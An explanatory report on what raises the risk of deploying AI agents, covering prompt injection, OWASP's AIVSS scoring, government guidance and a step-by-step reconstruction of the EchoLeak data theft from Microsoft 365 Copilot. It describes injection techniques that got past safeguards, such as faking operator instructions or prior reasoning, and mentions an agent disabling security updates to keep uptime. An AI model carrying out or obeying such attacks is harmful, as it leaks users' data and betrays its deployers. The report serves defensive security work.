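# What raises the risk of an AI agent deployment: untrusted input, persistent memory, delegation, MCP integrations and unattended operation

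## AI agents and the five features that raise their risk

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool can be any software the model has permission to use, such as a database search, a web browser, a command line or an email account. Companies use agents to write code, handle purchasing and answer customers. A person decides what to do with the text a plain chatbot produces, but an agent issues the refund or deletes the file itself. Its mistakes, and any actions someone tricks it into taking, therefore take effect without a person deciding first.

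The risk an AI agent poses depends heavily on its deployment, and the same model can be a minor risk in one company and a grave one in another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, identifies three design choices that can either contain a system's weaknesses or amplify them in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): how the system manages memory, which tools it authorizes, and how agents delegate work to one another. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. That guidance covers the same three choices and adds two more sources of risk: outside data that can carry hostile text, and processes that run faster than people can monitor them.

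### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and places the same loop at the heart of every agent. For an agent that answers customer support tickets, it would run like this:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the new ticket. This text fills the context window, which is everything the model reads at one step.
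2. The model produces either a finished reply or a request for a tool call, such as a lookup of the account that belongs to a certain email address.
3. The software carries out the call, and the database returns a record.
4. The software adds the record to the end of the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools and writes a final message.

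The model produces a request and conventional software executes it, so the model never accesses the database directly. A fixed rule or a human reviewer can refuse the request before the software runs it.

The text also accumulates. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, and Bolin notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls. A hostile sentence in the third tool result is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the software has replaced the conversation with a condensed version, as Codex does when space runs short. Even the condensed version may keep the sentence.

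### Instructions and data in the same window

Everything in the context window, including the company's policy, the customer's complaint and the database record, reaches the model as tokens, the numbered fragments into which software cuts text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database engine never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

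Developers do label the text. Codex gives every item in the prompt a role, and higher roles are supposed to carry more weight. The highest role is system, followed by developer, user and assistant. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how far a role decides which instruction a model obeys. Their benchmark has 1,080 tasks, each with up to five conflicting instructions. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied whether it reached the model in the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user's message, a tool result, or a note saved from an earlier session. In one trial, each of the five sources contained an instruction to use a different naming style for the same data fields, and Qwen3-8B used the style specified in the tool result.

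Across 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and almost 1.9 million replies, the order of conflicting lines strongly affected which one won. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first won in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either line, depending on the model. When the lines came in separate messages, the first won in only 23 to 63%. In tasks that required a tool call or a file, an operator's policy at the start of the prompt won less often in its proper system or developer role than the same words did as a labelled user message, for every model in every mode. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged.

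These were ordinary instructions rather than attacks, and the largest model had 122 billion parameters, so the figures do not carry over directly to the strongest commercial systems. Training also seems to help. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow a ranking of roles, and they followed the developer's instruction in most conflicts that involved an action. Still, the results fit the judgment in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

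An attacker can exploit the missing boundary remotely. In *indirect prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate does this without access to the recruiter's system. In a direct injection, the attacker writes the prompt themselves. A support ticket falls between these cases because the agent is supposed to act on the customer's request, but the company has no particular reason to trust the customer.

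An injection is worth attempting because the agent has permissions the attacker lacks. Security engineers use the term *confused deputy* for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. According to Hardy, the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's command, and had no way to keep the two separate.

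Hardy's remedy was to give the program a separate, specific permission for each file, so that a user could only pass on rights the user already had. David C accepts that such fixes work for ordinary programs but calls language models "inherently confusable", and concludes that designers can reduce the likelihood or the impact of an attack but cannot rule it out. An agent can also become a confused deputy without hidden text. In one scenario described by ASD's ACSC and its partners, an insider openly asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions cover both jobs, so it does both, although the insider had no right to delete logs.

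*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully secure an agent, because false data can corrupt what the agent does even when it obeys no outside command. For example, a ticket might contain no instructions but give someone else's account number as the sender's own. An agent that looks up that number will open the wrong record.

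### Likelihood, severity and what amplifies them

Risk here means the likelihood that something goes wrong multiplied by the severity of the harm if it does. Either can change without the other. Suppose one ticket in 10,000 misleads the support agent, and each such case costs the company $500. The expected loss is five cents a ticket. If the company then gives the agent bulk access to every customer's records, and the same mistake now costs $50,000, the expected loss rises to five dollars a ticket, even though the model is no easier to fool.

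An *amplifying factor* is a deployment feature that makes a given flaw or error more likely to cause harm, or makes the harm larger. The feature need not be a flaw itself. Bulk access to records, for example, may work as designed and serve a good business purpose. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, bases its scoring system for agent vulnerabilities on this idea and illustrates it with a database flaw that rates 8.0 on the usual ten-point scale. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP calls it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. The example is an argument rather than a measurement, but it shows how an agent can carry out steps that an attacker would otherwise have had to do by hand.

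Amplification also applies to honest mistakes. Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's security framework for AI, mentions an agent that emails the wrong "Mike" and so shares private data with someone outside the conversation. The mistake involves no attacker, and the damage depends on what the agent could attach.

An agent's risk also depends on whether anyone can undo its actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ties risk to the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions and to its level of autonomy. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, a legal summary of IMDA's framework, adds the field of use, access to sensitive data and outside systems, and the complexity of the task, and treats all these factors as affecting both impact and likelihood. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*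 note that a backup can restore files but can't undo a disclosure of private information.

The time before anyone discovers a problem is part of severity, but it deserves separate attention because different controls shorten it. An agent that misdirects 20 refunds a day will have misdirected 20 if somebody notices that evening, and 600 if it takes a month. Attackers can also lengthen the delay on purpose. Google describes a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that does nothing until the user says some unrelated word, and then the agent opens the front door. By then the action is hard to trace to the invitation.

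### The five features

- Untrusted input is any content reaching the model that someone outside the deployer's control could have written, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. It acts mainly on likelihood, because every stranger who can write to the agent can attempt an injection.
- Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. It acts mainly on the time before discovery, since a false or malicious entry can go on shaping the agent's work long after the conversation that produced it has ended.
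- Delegation means that one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task and hands parts of it to others, the sub-agents. It acts mainly on severity, because an error or a planted instruction in one agent can spread to others that have permissions of their own.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which AI applications connect to external tools and data, often tools that outside parties write and run. It acts mainly on severity, by widening what the agent can do, and it also adds to likelihood, because a third party's tool descriptions and results are one more source of text that may mislead the model.
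- Unattended operation means that an agent acts without a person reviewing its actions as they happen. It acts mainly on the time before discovery, and where a reviewer would have stopped an action outright, it raises the likelihood of harm as well.

Each use of "mainly" is a judgment, and others draw the lines differently. Google, for instance, treats an agent's autonomy as governing how severe a failure can be. That is reasonable if autonomy means how much an agent may do by itself. Unattended operation is narrower and concerns only whether anyone is watching. A company can give an agent sweeping powers and still have a person approve every use of them.

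### Two versions of one support agent

A company might use an agent to read customers' support tickets, look up their accounts and send replies. It could deploy the same model in either of two ways.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A member of staff approves each reply before it goes out | Runs day and night with nobody reviewing its actions as they happen |
| Memory | None; every ticket starts from a blank page | Long-term notes on customers and past cases |
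| Other agents | Works alone | Directs several sub-agents |
| Tools | A short allowlist, with account lookup and replies | Broad third-party tools over MCP |
| Input | Tickets written by strangers | Tickets written by strangers |

Both versions read tickets from strangers, so both are open to injection, and the model is equally easy to fool in each. They differ in what happens after the model is fooled. Suppose a ticket persuades it to reply with another customer's home address. In Version A, the lookup may well go through, but the reviewer has a chance to notice that the draft concerns the wrong person. Reviewers do miss things, and the UT Austin slides warn that approval prompts fail once people grow tired of them. If the reviewer misses this one, one address leaks, but nothing carries over to the next ticket. In Version B, the reply goes out immediately. The agent may also save a note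 that affects later cases, pass the request to a sub-agent with access to billing, or send the data to an outside tool.

A hypothetical scenario in the guidance from ASD's ACSC closely resembles Version B. An organization lets an agent triage support tickets and retrieve account details, then adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions that it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. Each step depends on a design decision, not on any unusual weakness in the model. Third-party tools can also fall outside protections that cover the rest of a system. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a command can reach, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers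 have to enforce their own limits.

Version A requires someone to read every reply, so a company with thousands of tickets a day will want to move toward Version B. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Opening customers' accounts arguably isn't such a task in either version.

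## How a risk rating counts these features

A company that runs agents usually knows of more weaknesses than it can fix at once, and a severity score helps it choose where to start. The standard score for ordinary software is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. CVSS covers the flaw and the harm it can do, but it has no entry for whether the program around the flaw keeps memory between sessions or runs without supervision. OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to such features. The project released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

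### How AIVSS builds a score

1. The assessor gives the flaw a CVSS v4.0 base score. This means choosing a value for each item on a fixed list, such as how an attacker reaches the system, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and how badly the attack harms the system itself and others connected to it. The string of chosen values is the flaw's *vector*. CVSS condenses the vector into a six-digit index and looks that up in a table of 270 precomputed scores, according to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026).
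2. The assessor rates ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full) and adds up the ratings to get the *factor sum*.
3. The factor sum determines the uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

   AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

4. The assessor adds the uplift to the CVSS score, adjusts for any controls in place, and rounds to one decimal:

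   AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and the top of the scale, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap the agent's features fill. A flaw with a CVSS score of 6 leaves a gap of four points. An agent with a factor sum of 5 fills half of it, or two points, before the threat multiplier is applied.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because it considers a demonstration easy to turn into an attack on an agent. A prompt injection is often plain language that needs no compiling, and attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for absent or weak controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.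 The default is 1, so a company has to show that its controls work before it can use a lower factor. The severity bands match those of CVSS, with Medium starting at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a public-relations agent relies on, and the agent then leaks internal information. The attack requires inside access and considerable skill, so its CVSS score is only 5.8. The agent's factors sum to 7.5, which adds 3.1 points and brings the final score to 8.9, at the top of the High band.

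### Where the five features enter

The table gives ratings on the ten factors for both versions of the support agent. Version A drafts replies for a person to approve, and Version B runs unattended with memory, sub-agents and broad third-party tools.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human sign-off | 0 | 1 |
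| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive planning and tool use | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-Determinism | Highly variable behavior with weak guards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory across sessions | 0 | 1 |
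| Identity | Takes on other roles, or crosses between customers' systems, as it runs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-Agent | Complex orchestration of several agents | 0 | 1 |
| Self-Modification | Alters its own tools, control flow or code | 0 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **3.0** | **7.0** |

Persistent memory is its own factor. Delegation counts under Multi-Agent, and also under Identity if the agents switch between accounts or permissions as they work. Unattended operation counts under Autonomy, which depends on whether the agent can commit an action without a person's approval.

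MCP connections come under Tools, but they don't fit the category well because OWASP rates tools by breadth and privilege, regardless of who wrote them. A company's own billing tool and a stranger's with the same permissions get the same rating, although only the stranger could put hostile text in the tool's description.

Untrusted input is counted through the CVSS vector, not as one of the ten factors. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker injects instructions into an agent that anyone on the internet can reach. The vector records this as AV:N, for access over a network, and PR:N, for no prior privileges, and the flaw's base score is 9.4. These codes don't show how many strangers can write to the agent or how often the model follows their instructions. An agent that follows one injection in two could have the same vector as one that follows one in a thousand, unless the assessor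 marks the attack on the more resistant agent as high in complexity. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection* makes a similar criticism of CVSS v4.0, finding that it doesn't capture how easily instructions can hijack an agent or the danger of combining components.

### Scores for the support agent

Suppose a ticket can trick the support agent into revealing part of another customer's record, and assume that this flaw has a CVSS score of 5.3. OWASP gives the same base score to a logging defect that any ordinary user can trigger and that does limited damage. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no credit for mitigation, the scores are:

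- Version A: 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.30 × 0.97 = 6.7, or Medium
- Version B: 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.70 × 0.97 = 8.5, or High

As intuition suggests, Version B is the more dangerous deployment of the same model. At this CVSS score, each full factor adds about 0.46 points. Restoring human approval of every action would lower Version B's score from 8.5 to 8.0, and removing its memory as well would lower it to 7.6. The score would fall to Medium, at 6.9, only if the company also removed the sub-agents and their identity switching.

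OWASP tells assessors to prioritize fixes by severity band and to treat scores within a band as equivalent. By that rule, having a reviewer check every action before Version B takes it would not change Version B's priority. That seems wrong for an agent that can issue refunds, and it happens because Autonomy is given a tenth of the factor sum.

Version A's rating could also change with the assessor's judgment. OWASP allows half a point for Persistence when memory lasts through a single session, and Version A keeps the whole of one ticket in its context window. That half point would raise its score to 6.9. If the assessor also judged its logs too poor to explain its actions and gave it a full point for Opacity, it would score 7.1 and be rated High.

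The gap between the two versions depends on the flaw they share:

| CVSS score of the flaw | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.4 (Medium) | 7.5 (High) |
| 5.3 | 6.7 (Medium) | 8.5 (High) |
| 8.0 | 8.6 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| 9.4 | 9.6 (Critical) | 9.8 (Critical) |

The way an agent is deployed changes the rating most for flaws that look minor on their own and hardly at all for the worst ones. This is partly unavoidable because the scale stops at 10, and a company should fix a flaw rated 9.4 promptly however the agent is deployed. But the CVSS score of an injection flaw tends to rise when strangers can reach the agent, so exposure to untrusted input leaves less room for the other four features to raise the rating.

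When a flaw's uplift is larger than its CVSS score, OWASP advises companies to focus on constraining the deployment rather than on patching the flaw. They might reduce the agent's autonomy, restrict its tools, shorten how long it keeps memories or add human oversight. The system is probably most useful for showing companies when most of the risk comes from their own choices, as it does when a score rises from 2.1 to 7.5.

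### Problems with the formula

Because the formula adds the factors together, memory raises Version B's score by the same 0.46 whether or not anyone reviews its work. In practice, memory adds more risk when nobody reviews the agent's work. Suppose a ticket leads the agent to save a false note about the refund policy. A reviewer would have a chance to catch the error in each reply the agent drafts from that note, but without review every reply goes out. OWASP calls agent features "force multipliers", but the formula only multiplies their sum by the room left on the scale and never multiplies one feature by another. OWASP separately asks assessors to consider risks that appear only when agents, tools and policies combine, but the formula doesn't include them. It also doesn't account for the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication in a single agent.

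The equal weights seem inconsistent with OWASP's own analysis. The same document contains a matrix of the factors that matter most for each kind of risk. For memory manipulation they are Persistence, Context and Opacity, and for cascading failures they are Autonomy, Multi-Agent, Non-Determinism and Opacity. The formula doesn't use this matrix, so dynamic identity counts as much as long-term memory in the score of a memory-poisoning flaw, unless the assessor decides that identity is irrelevant and rates it 0. OWASP's examples do rate some factors by their relevance to the particular attack.

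*SkillVetBench* (2026) proposes a score with unequal weights for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. An assessor rates five dimensions from 0 to 3, and the formula combines them on a ten-point scale. Three count double:

- how easily someone can steer the skill off its task
- how far harm spreads
- how much more dangerous the skill becomes when an agent chains it with others

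The sensitivity of the data and the difficulty of undoing the skill's actions are multiplied by only 1.5 because they often overlap with what CVSS already measures. The score is still a sum, so the chaining dimension can only record an assessor's opinion about interactions, and the weights are based on argument. But the score does account for interactions and for whether anyone can reverse the damage. Singapore's IMDA also treats reversibility as central to an agent's risk, but none of the ten AIVSS factors covers it.

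AIVSS can also count the same feature twice. Part of the CVSS vector covers harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one, and OWASP tells assessors to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools and delegation chains. Version B's tools and sub-agents would therefore raise its CVSS score and then count again in the factor sum. Using 5.3 for both versions avoids this, but an assessor who followed OWASP's instructions would probably start Version B from a higher score.

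Assessors can also read the factors differently. In OWASP's memory-poisoning example, the PR agent gets a full point for Self-Modification because the attack changes the knowledge it draws on. On that reading, Version B would also get the point because it writes its own long-term notes, and its score would rise to 8.9. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make purchases, counts Self-Modification only for agents that can alter their own code, prompt, configuration or policy. It counts Non-Determinism only when a decision by the language model helps the attack succeed. OWASP, by contrast, gives a full point for Non-Determinism to an agent that has installed a compromised software library, even though the library runs the attacker's code automatically at startup.

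*Beyond the Mandate* used AIVSS version 0.5, which had a different formula. That version averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat and mitigation terms. Of 48 threats to the payment protocol, eight reached the High band in at least one of the system designs studied. One threat, the reuse of a customer's signed authorization for a purchase, had a CVSS score of 8.9. Its factor sum was 4 with a single agent and 5 when several agents could reuse the authorization at once, which gave AIVSS scores of 6.3 and 6.7.

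Averaging therefore pulled a High flaw down to Medium because the system had few agentic features, which contradicts the idea that such features amplify risk. Version 0.8 fixes this because its uplift can never be negative. With the same inputs, it would give 9.3 and 9.4, both Critical. The comparison is approximate because version 0.8 also replaced the goal-driven planning factor with Language. Still, a flaw can move from Medium to Critical without any change in the system, so companies shouldn't compare scores across versions.

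The mitigation factor causes the largest jumps in the score. The score can't exceed 10 before mitigation, and strong mitigation multiplies it by 0.67, so a flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7. A company can therefore never rate such a flaw High, however severe it is. With strong mitigation, OWASP's tool-misuse example, in which an attacker on the internet uses an agent to infect internal systems, would fall from 9.9 to 6.6.

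OWASP also calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but it is a floor only before mitigation. With strong mitigation, Version A would score 4.5, below its CVSS score of 5.3. A rating that takes controls into account should arguably be able to fall below one that ignores them, so the inconsistency matters less than the size of the reduction. For Version B, rating the mitigation as "strong" lowers the score by 2.8 points, almost as much as all its agentic features added.

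OWASP sets a demanding standard for calling mitigation "strong". The controls must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions, and they should block the action if they fail. Few companies could honestly claim this for attacks that exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. An assessor should also avoid counting one control twice. Version A already scores 0 for Autonomy because a person approves its replies, so treating that person as strong mitigation would credit the company twice.

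### OWASP's caveats and its survey

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they put flaws in order but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across flaws or rank a 9.7 above a 9.4. The same reasoning applies to the inputs, where a rating of 0.5 means "partial". Adding up the ratings assumes that partial autonomy is half as dangerous as full autonomy and exactly as dangerous as partial memory, but nothing establishes either.

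OWASP describes the 0.67 for strong mitigation as provisional. The rating's designers agreed on the figure among themselves and intend to adjust it as organizations report how well their mitigations work. They chose it because they judged that no control can remove all the risk that an agent's features add.

The ten worked examples suggest that AIVSS may not separate urgent flaws from ordinary ones well. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, covering every band from Low to Critical, while their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with three High and seven Critical. The examples assume no mitigation and mostly feature powerful agents, so real assessments may spread out more. But even an attack that gradually steers an online assistant with no relevant tools into giving inaccurate answers scores 7.1. Language, Context, Non-Determinism and Opacity each add a full point to that score, and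 most agents built on language models will get at least part of each point.

An appendix reports a December 2025 survey in which project contributors ranked the ten core risks by severity. OWASP presents the survey as an outside check on the model. Respondents ranked access control violations highest, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. But goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten worked examples, and cascading failures, which ranked near the bottom of the survey, score 9.4. Some of this mismatch comes from the choice of scenarios, since each example scores a single incident and the goal-manipulation incident is mild.

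The survey is weak evidence. The respondents contributed to the framework, so they aren't independent judges of it, and the text doesn't give their number. Their average rankings differed by at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as support for a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", although version 0.8 gives every factor the same weight. More importantly, a ranking of risk categories can't show whether agents with higher scores have more or costlier incidents. Testing that would require incident records for agents whose scores were assigned without knowledge of the outcome.

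### Ratings without a number

OWASP is also working on a decision tree to accompany the scores, using an existing method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a page from the vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, lists four outcomes for the tree: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. The page still has a placeholder for the description. A tree could handle interactions better than a sum, because the answer to a question about memory could depend on the answer to an earlier one about oversight.

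Other frameworks give companies a list of things to check. The best known is probably the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 after work by hundreds of experts. Its entries line up with the five features as follows:

- **Untrusted input:** Agent Goal Hijack.
- **Persistent memory:** Memory and Context Poisoning.
- **Delegation:** Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures, and Identity and Privilege Abuse.
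- **MCP and other tools:** Tool Misuse and Exploitation, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, and Unexpected Code Execution.
- **Unattended operation:** no entry of its own. Human–Agent Trust Exploitation and Rogue Agents come closest.

The grouping is approximate because many attacks involve several features. OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten entries, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Untrusted input is therefore involved in more than half of the Top 10, although AIVSS has no factor for it. OWASP derived the Top 10 largely from the AIVSS risk categories and states that the overlap between the two is not independent confirmation.

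OWASP also keeps a separate list for language model applications in general. Its 2026 edition moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*. The term covers systems with more power or freedom than their task requires, so the higher ranking puts more emphasis on deployment choices.

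*Baseline Risks*, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), lists 21 risks under seven headings based on the parts of an agent, including tools, memory, architecture and monitoring, and links each risk to controls. It doesn't score the risks, but it makes some distinctions that AIVSS misses. Its memory risks, for example, include an agent saving its own momentary mistake and later relying on it, with no attacker involved. Under architecture, it treats two multi-agent designs separately. In a chain where each agent trusts the one before, an early error grows as it passes along the chain. In a design with one controlling agent, a single fault can send bad instructions to all the others. AIVSS could give both designs the same Multi-Agent rating.

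The guidance that ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies published in May 2026 groups risks by how things go wrong. It has five categories:

- *Privilege risks* arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. In the agencies' main example, an attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's power to approve payments.
- *Design and configuration risks* come from decisions made before the agent runs, as in the agencies' scenario of a support agent with a poorly vetted scheduling component.
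- *Behavior risks* include an agent that meets its goal in a harmful way. An agent with orders to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also place deception and deliberate manipulation by attackers here.
- *Structural risks* come from connections between components. In one scenario, a small coordination fault makes agents replan and hand off vague tasks until they strain the system. Some agents then produce false outputs that others accept, and one picks a malicious outside tool.
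- *Accountability risks* arise when nobody can establish which component caused an outcome. If planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a wrong payment, the explanation may lie scattered across several incomplete logs.

These categories overlap and the agencies don't rank them, so a company couldn't use them to decide which of two flaws to fix first. Delegation, for example, appears under privilege, structure and accountability, and untrusted input appears both under behavior and among the general weaknesses of language models.

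The agencies first ask whether the company should give the task to an agent at all. They suggest limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work and considering alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. A company that goes ahead should give the agent narrow access at first and expand it in stages. It should classify the agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and its staff, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies advise this caution because the field's standards and tests are immature. Until those improve, they advise companies to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

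This advice can conflict with a numerical score. Version A's Medium rating describes one flaw in an agent that is already allowed to open customers' accounts, while the agencies' test concerns whether to allow that at all. The agencies also argue that examining components one at a time is insufficient, because failures often come from interactions between models, people, tools and safeguards. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines a whole system, including the people who control it. This takes more work than filling in ten ratings and doesn't produce a score, but it can represent interactions that an AIVSS sum leaves out, such as a false memory becoming more dangerous once nobody reads the replies.

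In June 2026, OWASP took a step toward rating combinations with a grid that compares an agent with the company's ability to govern it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) lists six types of deployment, from AI tools that staff use without approval to agents that a company builds itself, and four levels of governance, from improvised to continuous oversight. Green cells mark a match, yellow cells possible gaps in oversight, and red cells deployments that the company isn't equipped to govern. If the support company built Version B itself, the agent would be the "custom in-house" type. The second-highest level of governance requires human involvement in high-impact decisions. Nobody reviews Version B's actions, so the company could qualify for that level only if refunds and account access didn't count as high-impact.

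## Untrusted input from the internet

An injection succeeds against either version of the support agent only if the attacker can write to something the agent reads, the text reaches the context window, and the model acts on it. An attacker who wants data also needs a way to get it out. Defenses target different steps in this process.

### From planted text to harmful action

Anyone can email a public address or open a support ticket. Visitors can add text to a website the company controls by leaving reviews and comments. Strangers can usually report bugs or propose changes in a public code repository, and a coding agent that sorts those reports will read whatever they wrote. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that uploaded files and tool responses can also carry instructions. The descriptions of outside tools can carry them too.

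Sometimes a user points the agent at untrusted text, for example by asking for a summary of a web page. In other cases, software chooses the text. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. This lets a model answer questions about private files that weren't in its training data, but the user may never have opened the document that contains the attack. The attacker only has to write something that the search is likely to pick up. If the agent saves the text to its persistent memory, the text can reappear in later sessions.

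Nothing in a model's design stops it from following instructions in an email, and attackers word their text to make the model more likely to obey. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a public contest in attacking agents, describes several approaches that often worked. Some contestants imitated the operator's instructions. Others faked earlier reasoning in which the model had already decided that the action was allowed, or announced that a new session with different rules had begun. An attack can also look like a routine request from a colleague.

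Some attacks succeed as soon as the agent acts, as when it issues a refund or deletes a file. To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to get it out. The agent could send it with an email tool, but any request for a web page or image can also carry data, because the address can contain text and the site's owner can see every address requested. The support agent provides an even simpler route. It replies to whoever sent the ticket, so an attacker only has to get it to include information the sender shouldn't see. This is why outside communication is one part of the "lethal trifecta".

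### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have access to. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's published research. Copilot had three relevant protections: a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that allowed images to load only from approved sites. The attack got past all three:

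1. The attacker emailed an employee. The message read like an ordinary business request to a person, so the classifier didn't flag it. It also asked that the answer not mention the email.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and the retrieval software added the email to the prompt along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions. It picked out sensitive information from the context window and wrote it into the address of a link in its answer. The link filter didn't recognize the form in which Copilot wrote this link, so it left the link in place.
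4. The link pointed to an image. The employee's software tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared, which sent the request without a click.
5. The browser rule would have blocked a request to the attacker's own site. But the approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The link went through that service, which contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data as part of the address.

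The employee would have seen at most a broken image. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click", although the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, completed a fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on June 11, 2025. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. The researchers extracted data from a real product in a controlled demonstration, which proves that the attack was possible but does not show how often criminals attempt it.

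Copilot was a confused deputy here. The attacker had no account and could not ask Copilot anything, but Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. Copilot could not send email, but the software that displayed its answers provided a way to send data out. A company that reviewed only Copilot's list of tools might have missed this.

Microsoft has since started stripping such links and images from incoming outside content, and it reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Reddy and Gujral also recommend strictly separating outside text from internal documents in the prompt, by tagging the outside text and instructing the model to treat it as non-authoritative. Like role labels, the tags would not guarantee this separation. Reddy and Gujral accept that restricting outside text makes Copilot less useful, since it may ignore relevant emails.

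The case also shows how much a severity score depends on the assessor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (High). Both treated it as a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network without privileges or any action by the user. The 1.8-point difference is as large as the gap between the two versions of the support agent in the earlier AIVSS example.

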